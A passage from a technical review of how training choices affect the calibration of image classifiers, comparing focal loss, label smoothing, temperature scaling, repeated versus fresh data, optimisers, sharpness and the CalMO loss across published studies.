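On CIFAR-100, after the same number of epochs, ECE was five times as high with log loss as with focal loss. Focal loss lowered accuracy by about 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. With a ResNet-101, the drop on Tiny-ImageNet was 2.1 points, well beyond the variation between runs. Mukhoti and colleagues had found no consistent drop in accuracy.

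Margin-based smoothing had little effect on the two CIFAR datasets. A margin of 10 allows a confidence of 99.96% with ten classes and 99.5% with a hundred, so it hardly limits the confidence of a clear answer.

### Underconfidence on CIFAR-10

Label smoothing more than halved ECE on CIFAR-100 but slightly raised it on CIFAR-10. The same happened with the ResNet-101, where ECE on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.3% to 4.1%.

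The likely reason is that smoothing made the network underconfident there. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.05, the target for the correct class is 95.5%, while the ResNet-50 was right on 94.8% of the test pictures. If its mean confidence on those pictures was no higher than the target, it exceeded accuracy by at most 0.7 points. In that case, at least 1.5 points of the 3.7% ECE came from underconfidence. The true figure is probably larger, because a network is usually somewhat less confident on new pictures than on those it trained on.

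Temperatures from the 2020 study also suggest that smoothing can make networks underconfident. With the same smoothing strength on CIFAR-10, the best temperatures for four networks were 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 for log loss. The most accurate of the four, a wide ResNet, had the lowest temperature, and smoothing raised its ECE from 3.2% to 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, where the networks made four to five times as many errors, the best temperatures with smoothing were between 1.0 and 1.2. A target of about 95% is too low for a network that is nearly always right on clear pictures, but still allows overconfidence in one that is right three times out of four.

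### Calibration after correction

These comparisons use the networks' probabilities as they come out of training. People can correct those probabilities afterwards, for example by temperature scaling, and Wang, Feng and Zhang argued in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks: Do Not Be Afraid of Overconfidence* (2021) that doing so changes how the losses rank. They trained a ResNet-32 on three image datasets and a smaller network on news posts, five times for each loss. The table gives average ECE before and after temperature scaling.

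| Data | Log loss | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 3.03% → 0.72% | 1.84% → 1.35% | 1.01% → 0.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43% → 0.95% | 2.72% → 2.54% | 3.00% → 1.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53% → 1.35% | 2.27% → 1.37% | 2.34% → 2.14% |
| News posts (20 Newsgroups) | 20.82% → 3.11% | 5.85% → 5.22% | 3.82% → 3.77% |

Log loss was the worst of the three on every dataset before the correction and the best after it, though it then practically tied with label smoothing on CIFAR-100. The opposite of focal loss, $-(1+p)^{\gamma}\ln p$, gives more weight to examples the network already predicts with high confidence. It usually made the raw probabilities more overconfident, but after temperature scaling its ECE was lower than that of log loss on both CIFAR datasets. This advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10 with histogram binning, a correction that replaces each confidence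 with the accuracy of its bin.

The comparison favours log loss in one respect. Wang and colleagues chose each method's strength by its ECE before correction, but the best strength for the uncorrected probabilities may not be the best after temperature scaling. On the news posts, they therefore chose $\gamma=5$, which reduced accuracy from 72.9% to 59.2%. In a separate test on the same data, $\gamma=1$ gave the lowest corrected ECE of all the focal and inverse focal settings, including log loss.

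The 2020 study had already compared the losses after temperature scaling, on eleven combinations of network and dataset. Networks trained with label smoothing had a higher ECE than those trained with log loss on all eleven, which supports the objection. Focal loss with the variable $\gamma$ had a lower ECE than log loss on all eleven, which contradicts it, although some of the differences were tiny, such as 1.07% against 1.09%. With $\gamma$ fixed at 3, focal loss had a lower ECE on eight. The results were similar when the networks were compared by their log loss on the test data after temperature scaling. Focal loss was better than training with log loss on all nine image combinations and worse on both text ones, while label smoothing was worse on ten of the eleven.

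The two studies disagree about focal loss, and it is hard to say why because they used different networks and different rules for choosing $\gamma$. Wang and colleagues report similar results with a ResNet-110, so the small size of their main network is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The two studies largely agree about label smoothing.

Mukhoti and colleagues also point out a problem with relying on temperature scaling alone, which is that it lowers confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones. For the ResNet-50 trained with log loss on CIFAR-10, it reduced the share of test answers above 99% confidence from 95.9% to 7.3%. With both focal loss and temperature scaling, the share was 14.3%, and 99.9% of those answers were right.

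A temperature fitted to familiar pictures may also be wrong for unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues gave pictures of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how often the prediction for a house number had higher entropy than the prediction for a CIFAR-10 picture. Chance would give 50%. A ResNet-110 scored 60% with log loss and temperature scaling, and 91% with focal loss. A wide ResNet scored about 98% with either, so the benefit of focal loss depends heavily on the network.

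### Lost information about hard examples

Wang and colleagues attribute their results to the restrained networks no longer distinguishing easy pictures from hard ones. They recorded the epoch from which the network classified each CIFAR training picture correctly for the rest of training, and treated pictures learned late as hard. At the end of training, the pictures' largest logits covered a wide range with log loss but a narrow one with label smoothing, where the values for easy and hard pictures overlapped almost completely.

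In their account, limiting confidence during training mainly lowers average confidence to match accuracy, so the right strength for the limit depends on how accurate the network is. When they trained networks on 3,000 to 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, the best strength fell as the training set grew and accuracy rose. Even at the best strength, the networks remained overconfident on the images they were least sure of. A single temperature can't correct this, because it would have to lower confidence on hard images without lowering it on easy ones.

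Later work extends the concern to other methods. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for catching errors by filtering out low-confidence answers. Such filtering depends on how answers rank by confidence, which average calibration does not measure. According to Xie and colleagues, a 2023 study found that mixup contains a confidence penalty that can harm calibration. A variant designed to avoid this penalty reached an ECE of 2.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.4% for ordinary mixup, but did no better on Tiny-ImageNet. *h-calibration* argues more generally that methods of this kind have no guaranteed connection to calibration error. Focal loss, for example, made the film-review network severely underconfident.

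Training length still matters when the loss limits confidence. At each epoch, Wang and colleagues found the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test data, so no single temperature could remove the ECE that remained. With label smoothing, this remaining ECE started to rise at around epoch 10 on the house numbers and CIFAR-10. It started to rise after epoch 100 on CIFAR-100 and after epoch 50 on the news posts, when the learning rate dropped. Stronger smoothing made the rise earlier and larger. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network fits the hard pictures in later epochs, while smoothing holds down its confidence in the easy ones, until the two are difficult to tell apart by confidence. Longer training can therefore make a network's confidence less informative even if its average confidence stays close to its accuracy.

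## Repeated data against fresh data

In nearly all the experiments so far, the network saw the same training examples in every epoch, so longer training also meant more repetition. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *The Calibration Generalization Gap* by comparing a network trained repeatedly on a small set of pictures with one that got new pictures throughout.

### Cars and trucks

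CIFAR-10 has too few pictures for a long training run without repetition, so *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) used CIFAR-5m, an artificial version with five million training pictures. An image generator trained on CIFAR-10 produced the pictures, and a BiT network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 labelled them. They are a usable but imperfect substitute for the real ones. A wide ResNet trained on 50,000 real pictures had an error of 3.2% on real test pictures, compared with 8.8% for one trained on 50,000 artificial pictures.

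The main task was to tell cars from trucks, for which CIFAR-5m has about a million training pictures. In the repeated-data run, a small vision transformer trained on 10,000 pictures for 100 epochs. In the fresh-data run, the same kind of network saw about a million pictures once each. Both runs therefore processed about a million pictures in total.

Carrell and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, which avoids a complication in the earlier image experiments, where the turning point often came close to a cut in the rate. Weight decay was very weak, at 0.00001. They also left out data augmentation so that the network would fit the small training set easily.

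### Overconfidence on repeated pictures

Up to batch 608 of the repeated-data run, error and ECE fell together on the training and test pictures. The network still got more than 20% of the test pictures wrong, but its test ECE was below 5%, so its probabilities were fairly reliable.

By batch 992 the test error had fallen further, but test ECE had started to rise. The network now gave most of its test answers a confidence of 90% or more, and the reliability diagram showed that it was becoming overconfident.

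By batch 4,032 all the curves had roughly reached their final values. Training error and training ECE were close to zero. Most test answers were in the top confidence bin, and test ECE was close to the test error, which is its limit as every confidence nears 100%.

The hypothesis predicts this pattern, in which confidence exceeds accuracy by a growing margin while accuracy is still improving. The reliability diagrams are also more direct evidence than the ECE curves of Xie and colleagues, because they show that the probabilities were too high rather than too low.

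### The same amount of training on fresh pictures

Test ECE was nearly the same in both runs for about the first 500 batches. It then rose in the repeated-data run but stayed low to the end in the fresh-data run. The number of updates alone therefore can't explain the overconfidence.

The fixed classifier from the logistic regression example, which was right on 80% of new examples, shows why fresh data make such a difference. The slope of its log loss with respect to the score size $s$ was confidence minus accuracy, and the accuracy depends on which examples it trains on:

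$$\text{repeated examples, all fitted: }\;\sigma(s)-1 \qquad\qquad \text{fresh examples: }\;\sigma(s)-0.8$$

Training on repeated examples therefore keeps raising the scores. A fresh example is new data until the network trains on it, so the slope is zero at 80% confidence. Above 80%, further training lowers the scores.

The difference between the two runs may partly reflect accuracy. A network that has seen a million distinct pictures is more accurate than one that has seen 10,000, and a network with few errors cannot be very overconfident on average. Carrell and colleagues therefore also compared networks at similar test errors. They trained eight networks for 100 epochs each on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 pictures, and final ECE rose roughly in line with final test error. The fresh-data network had similar test errors as it improved during training, but its ECE was at or below about 5%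 over a wide range of them.

That comparison matches the networks on error but not on training length, because it sets a network partway through training against networks that had finished. The comparison at equal length has the opposite weakness, since the networks' errors differ. The fresh-data network was better calibrated in both comparisons, so neither the difference in error nor the difference in length is likely to be the whole explanation.

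Even without fresh data, the eight networks provide some evidence against training length as the cause of overconfidence. If the batches are the same size, a hundred epochs on 500 pictures take a twentieth as many updates as a hundred epochs on 10,000. Smaller training sets normally lead to higher test errors, and here higher errors went with higher ECE, so the networks with the fewest updates were probably the most overconfident.

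### Two claims that limit test ECE

Carrell and colleagues draw two general claims from their experiments, both for networks trained with log loss. The first is that networks are usually close to calibrated on their own training data, even early on, when they still get many of those data wrong:

$$\text{training ECE}\approx 0$$

The second is that calibration error differs between test and training data by no more than the error rate does:

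$$|\text{test ECE}-\text{training ECE}|\;\le\;|\text{test error}-\text{training error}|$$

The right-hand side is the generalisation gap. Test ECE can't be larger than training ECE plus the difference between them, so the two claims together give

$$\text{test ECE}\;\le\;\text{training ECE}+\text{generalisation gap}\;\approx\;\text{generalisation gap}$$

For example, if a network has a training error of 5%, a test error of 12% and a training ECE of 1%, its test ECE should be at most 8%. With fresh data, training and test error are nearly equal, so the limit stays close to zero. With repeated data, training error falls faster than test error, so the limit rises and allows more overconfidence.

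A little algebra shows when the limit should hold. Let $C$ be mean confidence and $A$ accuracy, each on the training or the test data. Then the overconfidence gap on the test data is always

$$C_{\text{test}}-A_{\text{test}}=(C_{\text{train}}-A_{\text{train}})+(A_{\text{train}}-A_{\text{test}})-(C_{\text{train}}-C_{\text{test}})$$

If the network is calibrated on its training data, the first bracket is zero. The second is the generalisation gap, and the third is how much less confident the network is on test pictures than on training pictures. Suppose accuracy and mean confidence are both 95% on training pictures, but on test pictures accuracy is 85% and mean confidence is 92%. The generalisation gap is 10 points and confidence drops by 3, so the network is 7 points overconfident on test pictures.

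If a network is calibrated on its training data, its overconfidence gap is no larger than its generalisation gap under the mild condition that it is no more confident on new pictures than on training pictures. Joo and Chung found that confidence was almost the same on training and unseen pictures, in which case the overconfidence of such a network would be close to the full generalisation gap.

The algebra also shows that the second claim is not very informative about the end of a repeated-data run. Once training error is zero, the generalisation gap equals the test error, which the overconfidence gap can never exceed anyway. The claim is more informative earlier in training, when the network still gets many training pictures wrong.

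Carrell and colleagues checked the second claim throughout training on several architectures, including ResNets, a DenseNet, AlexNet, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers. The difference in ECE rose roughly linearly with the difference in error and stayed below it. In an appendix, they repeated the experiments with all ten classes and 25,000 training pictures. Final test ECE rose almost linearly with test error across training sets of different sizes, and the difference in ECE again stayed below the difference in error for different architectures and model sizes.

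More data, heavier augmentation and smaller models tend to narrow the generalisation gap, so the claims imply that these changes should also improve calibration. But the gap may not cause overconfidence, and Carrell and colleagues themselves think similar mechanisms probably produce both.

The claims also set only an upper limit, so the generalisation gap can widen without making calibration worse. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) tests a two-layer network on artificial data, using a smooth measure of calibration error that needs no bins. With more training steps, the difference between test and training log loss grew, but the difference in calibration error showed no clear increase. Test calibration error fell with more data but not with more steps.

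### Why a network is calibrated on its training data

Good calibration on the training set is unsurprising towards the end of a repeated-data run, when confidence and accuracy are both close to 100%. It is more surprising at batch 608, when the network still makes many mistakes. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for two-class tasks in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*

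Some adjustments change a network's probabilities without using the pictures again, such as replacing every 0.9 with 0.8. Because log loss and squared error are proper scoring rules, a network is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its expected loss.

That condition is too strict for real networks, because some adjustments jump wildly between neighbouring probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gentle ones, in which the size of the correction changes no faster than the probability itself. The post-processing gap, pGap, is the largest reduction in squared error that a gentle adjustment can achieve. They prove that

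$$\text{smCE}^2\;\le\;\text{pGap}\;\le\;2\,\text{smCE}$$

Here $f$ is the predicted probability of a truck, and $y$ is 1 for a truck and 0 for a car. The smooth calibration error (smCE) is the largest average of $(y-f)\,\eta(f)$ over all functions $\eta$ that stay between −1 and 1 and change no faster than $f$.

If a network gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 for every picture and 80% of the pictures are trucks, the average of $y-f$ is −0.1, and setting $\eta=-1$ gives a smooth calibration error of 0.1. The squared error is 0.17, and replacing 0.9 with 0.8 lowers it to 0.16. The post-processing gap is therefore 0.01, which is the square of the smooth calibration error.

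A similar result holds for log loss, with adjustments to the logits instead of the probabilities. Temperature scaling is one such adjustment, if the correction isn't too large. So if some gentle adjustment would noticeably reduce the loss, the network is miscalibrated, and if none would, its calibration error is small.

The theorem holds for any set of data, including the training set. If no gentle adjustment would reduce the training loss by much, the network must be nearly calibrated on its training data, even if it gets many examples wrong. A few extra layers are enough to compute such an adjustment, so Błasiok and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent on a deep network will already have found any that would reduce the loss substantially. The conjecture is least certain in the middle of training, when Morosini and colleagues found that training ECE rose to a peak before it fell.

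Logistic regression can't make the adjustment, so it can be badly miscalibrated even with unlimited data. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, half of the inputs belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. A logistic curve can't match these steps. The curve with the lowest log loss gives class 1 a probability of about 81% at an input of 1, but the true frequency is 50% just below that point and 100% just above it.

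A network is calibrated on new data only if no gentle adjustment to its predictions would reduce the test loss, which training does not minimise directly. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why calibration has varied so much between generations of networks. The image classifiers of 2017 fitted small datasets completely, so a low training loss was weak evidence of a low test loss. The two losses are almost the same when the dataset is very large or when training makes a single pass over the data, as in much language-model training.

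Their theorems about training assume that it minimises the loss on the whole population of examples, so they don't cover overfitting. By one of them, if the loss includes a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the model's complexity, and a gentle adjustment adds at most 1 to that complexity, the best model has a smooth calibration error of at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) extends the approach to a finite training set, using an L2 penalty and treating the difference between training and test calibration separately.

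### Limits of the car and truck experiment

Carrell and colleagues describe both of their claims as informal and not universally true. They prove neither, and they don't specify which networks the claims cover or how close to zero training ECE has to be.

A network labelled the pictures, so each label follows from the picture by a fixed rule, and a good enough classifier could in principle always be right. Real labels are often ambiguous or wrong. To be calibrated on such labels, a network trained on fresh data would have to settle at intermediate confidences, which is a harder test than becoming certain and correct. The theory suggests that the network would stay calibrated in that case, but the experiment doesn't show this.

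The main comparison also covers only two extremes, 100 passes over 10,000 pictures and a single pass over a million. It does not test cases in between, such as ten passes over 100,000, so it does not show how much repetition it takes to make a network overconfident. Augmentation is another intermediate case, since its altered copies fall between exact repeats and entirely new pictures. Most image classifiers train with it, so their calibration may deteriorate later or less than in this experiment.

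Binned ECE is a smaller concern, because a rise to nearly the whole error rate can hardly come from the choice of bins.

### Large pretrained image models

Minderer and colleagues (2021) doubted that the amount of pretraining explained why some model families were well calibrated, although their results seem to fit this account. The families that were both accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet were vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and BiT, all pretrained on large labelled datasets, the largest with about 300 million pictures or more. But when Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million pictures, they found no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, the smallest model's ECE was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% respectively, and a larger model's was 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36%.

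The scaled figures are weak evidence about overconfidence, because temperature scaling removes most of it. The three sets of models also differ in how long they trained. The controlled BiT experiment described at the start provides better evidence. Minderer and colleagues trained a separate model for each length of pretraining and adapted the learning-rate schedule to that length. For the larger BiT, longer pretraining lowered the error from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%.

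The measurement may understate that rise. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins, and they show that using so many inflates ECE more for less accurate models, here the model with less training. They also show that changing the number of bins can reverse the relation between error and ECE among BiT models, so a difference of 0.9 points calls for some caution.

This experiment and the one with cars and trucks measured calibration at different points, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In BiT, more steps made calibration slightly worse and the number of distinct pictures hardly mattered, while in the vision transformer that number mattered a great deal. Carrell and colleagues tested the network on the task it had just learned. Minderer and colleagues pretrained BiT on one dataset, fine-tuned every model on ImageNet and then measured its calibration there. Repetition in pretraining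 could make a network overconfident about the pretraining classes without making it overconfident about ImageNet. The fine-tuning pictures were the same for every model, so the BiT experiment doesn't test repetition during fine-tuning.

Longer pretraining was still worthwhile in one practical test. Minderer and colleagues imagined a user who either accepts a model's answer and risks a large penalty if it is wrong, or rejects the answer for a fixed penalty. In most of the cases they tried, the BiT model with more pretraining led to a lower total penalty than the one with less, because its higher accuracy outweighed its worse calibration.

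Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture explained most of the differences in calibration between model families, because the best-calibrated families did not use convolution. But architecture alone can't be enough, since a vision transformer became severely overconfident in the car and truck experiment when trained on 10,000 pictures. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) also disputes the explanation, because it found that ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, was better calibrated than a vision transformer when both learned from labelled pictures. Models trained to match pictures with captions were overconfident, while those trained on labels were slightly underconfident, which suggests that the training data and the loss may matter more than the architecture.

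In the most recent large comparison, *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six already trained networks on ImageNet and found that the three newest designs were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4%, while a vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8%. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was about 77%. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE to 1.6%, so most of the miscalibration came from logits that were too small overall, whereas those of the 2017 ResNets were too large.

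The two comparisons differ on whether ConvNeXt or the vision transformer is better calibrated, perhaps because they used different versions of the models. Hekler and colleagues do not identify the cause of the underconfidence, but list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation as possibilities. Label smoothing is a plausible cause, since the only family trained with it in the 2021 study was also strongly underconfident. These results show that a modern training recipe can produce networks whose confidence is well below their accuracy, but not how that gap changed during training.

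The underconfidence may also depend on the size of the dataset. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on four sets of medical images, ranging from 780 breast scans to about 109,000 retinal scans. The more accurate networks had higher calibration error on ImageNet but lower error on the medical images, where the convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers. Hekler and colleagues attribute the difference to training, above all to extensive pretraining on images similar to the test images, which is seldom possible in medicine.

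## Five optimisers on CIFAR-10

Two networks trained on the same pictures for the same number of steps can end up differently calibrated if their optimisers differ. Morosini and colleagues tested this by training a small network with five optimisers, each at four learning rates, and tracking its ECE throughout. The network had two hidden layers of 200 units each and trained with log loss on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with another 5,000 for validation.

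- Gradient descent computes the gradient on the whole training set and takes a step downhill.
- SGD (stochastic gradient descent) does the same with a small random batch at each step.
- AdamW gives each weight its own step size, which depends on how large its recent gradients were, and adds weight decay.
- SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) first moves the weights a short way uphill, computes the gradient there and then applies it to the original weights.
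- Muon rescales each update so that all directions contribute about equally, which shortens steps in steep directions and lengthens them in flat ones.

### Sharpness and the edge of stability

Morosini and colleagues kept the network small so that they could often measure sharpness, which is expensive to compute. Sharpness is how strongly the loss curves around the current weights, in the direction where it curves most. For a single weight $w$ and a loss of $\frac{a}{2}w^2$, the sharpness is $a$, and one step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to

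$$(1-\eta a)\,w$$

If $a=20$, a learning rate of 0.09 multiplies $w$ by −0.8 at each step, so $w$ jumps across the minimum but gets closer to it. A learning rate of 0.11 multiplies $w$ by −1.2, so each jump is larger than the last. Gradient descent therefore becomes unstable when sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that real networks usually train at this limit. Their main example was a network of the same size, also trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Its sharpness rose until it reached $2/\eta$, then stayed at or just above that limit. The weights began to swing back and forth, and the loss jumped up and down from step to step but kept falling over the long run. This regime is called the edge of stability. With log loss, sharpness drops again near the end of training, because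 log loss curves very little for examples with large margins.

Cutting the learning rate raises the limit on sharpness, and when Cohen and colleagues did this partway through training, sharpness immediately started rising again. This could help explain why the calibration of the 2017 and 2026 ResNets began to worsen near a learning rate cut. The connection is only a conjecture, because those networks trained on small batches, where sharpness depends on the learning rate but doesn't settle at a fixed limit.

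### Calibration error and sharpness during training

On the training images, ECE and sharpness both started low, rose as the network approached the edge of stability, peaked at about the same time and then fell. Morosini and colleagues saw this with all five optimisers, and again on CIFAR-100. The table gives the average correlation between ECE and sharpness during training.

| Optimiser | Training ECE | Test ECE |
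|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SGD | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

Measuring calibration error without bins gave nearly the same correlations, so binning did not cause them. For Muon, the test correlation varied so much between learning rates that it can't be distinguished from zero.

A high correlation shows only that two curves move together. It doesn't show whether they rose to the end or rose and then fell, how much ECE changed, or whether the network was overconfident or underconfident. When Morosini and colleagues trained with squared error instead of log loss, ECE and sharpness again rose together, but the network was severely underconfident. They had applied squared error to the raw logits, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine. Softmax turns a perfect fit to these targets into a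 confidence of only 23%.

How an optimiser moves along the steep directions seems to matter more for training ECE than sharpness itself. SAM kept sharpness lower than gradient descent and SGD did, but its training ECE peaked at about the same height and took longer to fall. The peak was much lower for Muon and for BulkSGD, a variant of SGD that removes the steepest directions from each update, even though BulkSGD's sharpness rose into the thousands.

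The hypothesis, however, concerns new pictures. In some runs test ECE got worse late in training, after sharpness and training ECE had already improved.

### Muon and very large margins

Muon, whose near-zero training ECE came with severe overconfidence on test pictures, also produced unusually large margins on the training pictures.

The low training ECE and the overconfidence can both come from the same growth in the logits. Once a network gets every training picture right, its accuracy in every bin is 100%, so

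$$\text{training ECE}=1-\text{mean confidence}$$

At that stage, training ECE measures underconfidence, which larger margins remove. But when the network misclassifies a test image, large logits make it confident in the wrong answer.

It is unclear whether Muon causes overconfidence in its own way or just produces it in fewer steps. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) found that one step of Muon lowers the loss more than one step of Adam, the optimiser AdamW is based on, does, because curvature cancels less of the gain. In logistic regression, confidence depended on the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so a model trained with an optimiser that makes more progress per step would need fewer steps to become equally overconfident. Comparing the optimisers at equal training loss would help separate the two explanations.

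Another optimiser, OrthoGrad, removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, as Prieto and colleagues did for modular addition. This helps test whether weight growth causes overconfidence. *OrthoGrad Improves Neural Calibration* (2025) reports an ECE of 16.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 16.8% for SGD, and a best temperature of 2.66 instead of 2.80. If weight growth were the main cause of overconfidence, we would expect a larger improvement. But steps at right angles to the weights still lengthen them, so OrthoGrad doesn't prevent the growth completely.

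### A bound on calibration error

Morosini and colleagues explain the difference between training and test data with a theorem about margins. The robust margin of a picture, $m_\varepsilon$, is the smallest margin the network gives to any version of the picture altered by at most $\varepsilon$. With $K$ classes, they prove that

$$\text{ECE}\;\le\;(K-1)\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-m_\varepsilon}\right]$$

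where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pictures. The proof has three steps. ECE is at most the average distance between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For each picture, that distance is at most the probability the network gives to all the incorrect classes together. With an ordinary margin of $m$, each of the $K-1$ incorrect classes has at most $e^{-m}$ times the probability of the correct one, so their total is at most $(K-1)e^{-m}$. The robust margin is never larger than the ordinary one, so using it can only raise the bound.

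The bound also holds with ordinary margins. If a ten-class network has a margin of 10 on every training picture, its training ECE is at most $9e^{-10}$, or about 0.04%. After interpolation, training on log loss keeps raising all the training margins, which drives training ECE towards zero. Morosini and colleagues also prove that training ECE at this stage is at least $1/K$ times the average of $e^{-m}$. Sharpness has a similar upper bound if small changes to the weights never change the logits too strongly. This explains why sharpness and training ECE fall together at the end.

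On test data, nothing raises the margins of the pictures the network gets wrong. Those margins are negative, so each wrong answer contributes more than 1 to the average, and the average is always at least the error rate. With ten classes, the bound is at least nine times the error rate. When the error rate is above about 11%, the bound exceeds 100% and doesn't restrict ECE, which can't be higher than 100%.

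An upper bound can't show that ECE is high, either. A network that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has an ECE of zero, although the bound is at least 180%. The theorem therefore explains why training ECE must fall, and it allows test ECE to rise but doesn't predict a rise. It also doesn't explain why ECE and sharpness rise together before interpolation, since two quantities with the same high upper bound can move independently. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour after interpolation can't explain the correlation earlier in training, and they don't claim that their bounds are tight.

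### Are networks calibrated on their training data?

The peak in training ECE conflicts with Carrell and colleagues' claim that networks usually stay nearly calibrated on their own training data.

Architecture is one possible reason. Błasiok and colleagues expected good training calibration from deep networks that can compute corrections to their own probabilities, and a network with two hidden layers has less capacity to do so. The learning rate could also matter. At the edge of stability the weights oscillate, so the logits may be temporarily too large or too small. Batch size may also contribute. Cohen and colleagues describe earlier experiments with SGD in which smaller batches kept sharpness lower. If training ECE follows sharpness, small batches should lower its peak. Small batches can't be the whole explanation, though, because the peak also appeared with SGD.

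The conflict may also be smaller than it seems, because the correlations don't show how high the peak was. One could test the role of the learning rate by training the same network at a rate so small that sharpness never reaches $2/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues did this with log loss, and training took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000 at a larger rate. If training ECE stayed near zero in such a run, the edge of stability would be the likely cause of the peak.

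### CalMO

Morosini and colleagues used the bound to design a training loss, CalMO, which adds two penalties to log loss. One penalises differences between the network's probabilities for a picture and those for a slightly altered copy, chosen to make the loss as high as possible. The other penalises margins that change quickly when the picture changes. Both are meant to keep a large margin on a training picture from shrinking sharply on similar pictures.

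They tested CalMO on a ResNet-20 with 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images and four optimisers. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, or about 28 epochs. The table gives test ECE, with accuracy in brackets, at the step with the lowest validation loss, averaged over three runs.

| Optimiser | Log loss | Label smoothing | Focal loss | CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 8.1% (75.2%) | 8.2% (81.0%) | 2.9% (78.0%) | 5.6% (80.1%) |
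| AdamW | 6.1% (80.7%) | 5.9% (85.8%) | 4.2% (80.5%) | 4.5% (83.2%) |
| Muon | 6.5% (80.3%) | 4.5% (82.4%) | 2.5% (78.7%) | 1.9% (81.7%) |
| SAM | 2.0% (85.0%) | 6.7% (86.2%) | 8.9% (84.0%) | 1.7% (85.8%) |

CalMO helped most with Muon, where neither penalty was enough alone. ECE was 4.6% with only the second penalty and 5.2% with only the first. With SGD, focal loss had a lower ECE than CalMO, and with AdamW the two were about equal. With SAM, the difference between CalMO and log loss was smaller than the variation between runs. Focal loss and label smoothing made calibration much worse with SAM, probably because SAM already limits confidence and limiting it further made the network underconfident.

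CalMO gave a slightly higher training ECE than log loss with every optimiser, for example 0.8% against 0.3% with Muon. Because the network classified nearly all the training pictures correctly, the higher ECE means that CalMO left it a little less confident about them, so a training ECE of zero is a poor goal.

The bound gives little support to CalMO, because every network in the table had an error rate above 11%. Part of the improvement with SGD may also come from CalMO's higher accuracy, which leaves less room for overconfidence. Still, training longer with ordinary log loss was no substitute for CalMO, because the log-loss networks did best on validation data well before step 10,000 and then got worse, all within 28 epochs.

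With log loss, Muon's test ECE was about the same as AdamW's and lower than SGD's. The small network's severe overconfidence may therefore not be typical of Muon, or choosing the checkpoint by validation loss may have prevented most of it here.

### Larger networks and finished models

These experiments use small networks and small images, largely because measuring sharpness takes so much computation. Studies of larger networks mostly compare models after training, and in those comparisons the link between sharpness and calibration can reverse. Mason-Williams, Ekholm and Huszar (2024), in *Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration*, varied the regularisation and found that calibrated models were typically sharper than their baselines.

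A larger follow-up, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025), found the same. It trained ResNet-18s from the same ten starting points for each kind of regularisation. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with sharpness measured by the Fisher–Rao norm, which does not change when one merely rescales the layers against each other.

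| Training | Test accuracy | Test ECE | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 18.6% | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 17.4% | 0.07 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 10.8% | 0.11 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 7.7% | 3.9 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 1.4% | 5.6 |

The flattest network was the most overconfident, which fits how log loss behaves after interpolation. The unregularised network had fitted every training picture, so its margins could grow until the loss around its weights was almost flat. The network with augmentation and SAM got about 98% of its training pictures right, which left more curvature. Low sharpness at the end of training can therefore reflect extreme confidence in the training pictures. These results don't contradict the correlations within a single run, because they compare different trained networks and use different measures of sharpness.

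SAM's advantage on test data holds at larger scale. In *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained networks on ImageNet with and without SAM. It lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 3.4% to 1.5%, and that of a small vision transformer from 9.7% to 1.8%. The transformer's error fell by only about 4 points, so higher accuracy can't explain all of the 7.9-point drop in its ECE. On CIFAR, SAM's ECE was lower than SGD's throughout training, so its advantage did not depend on when training stopped.

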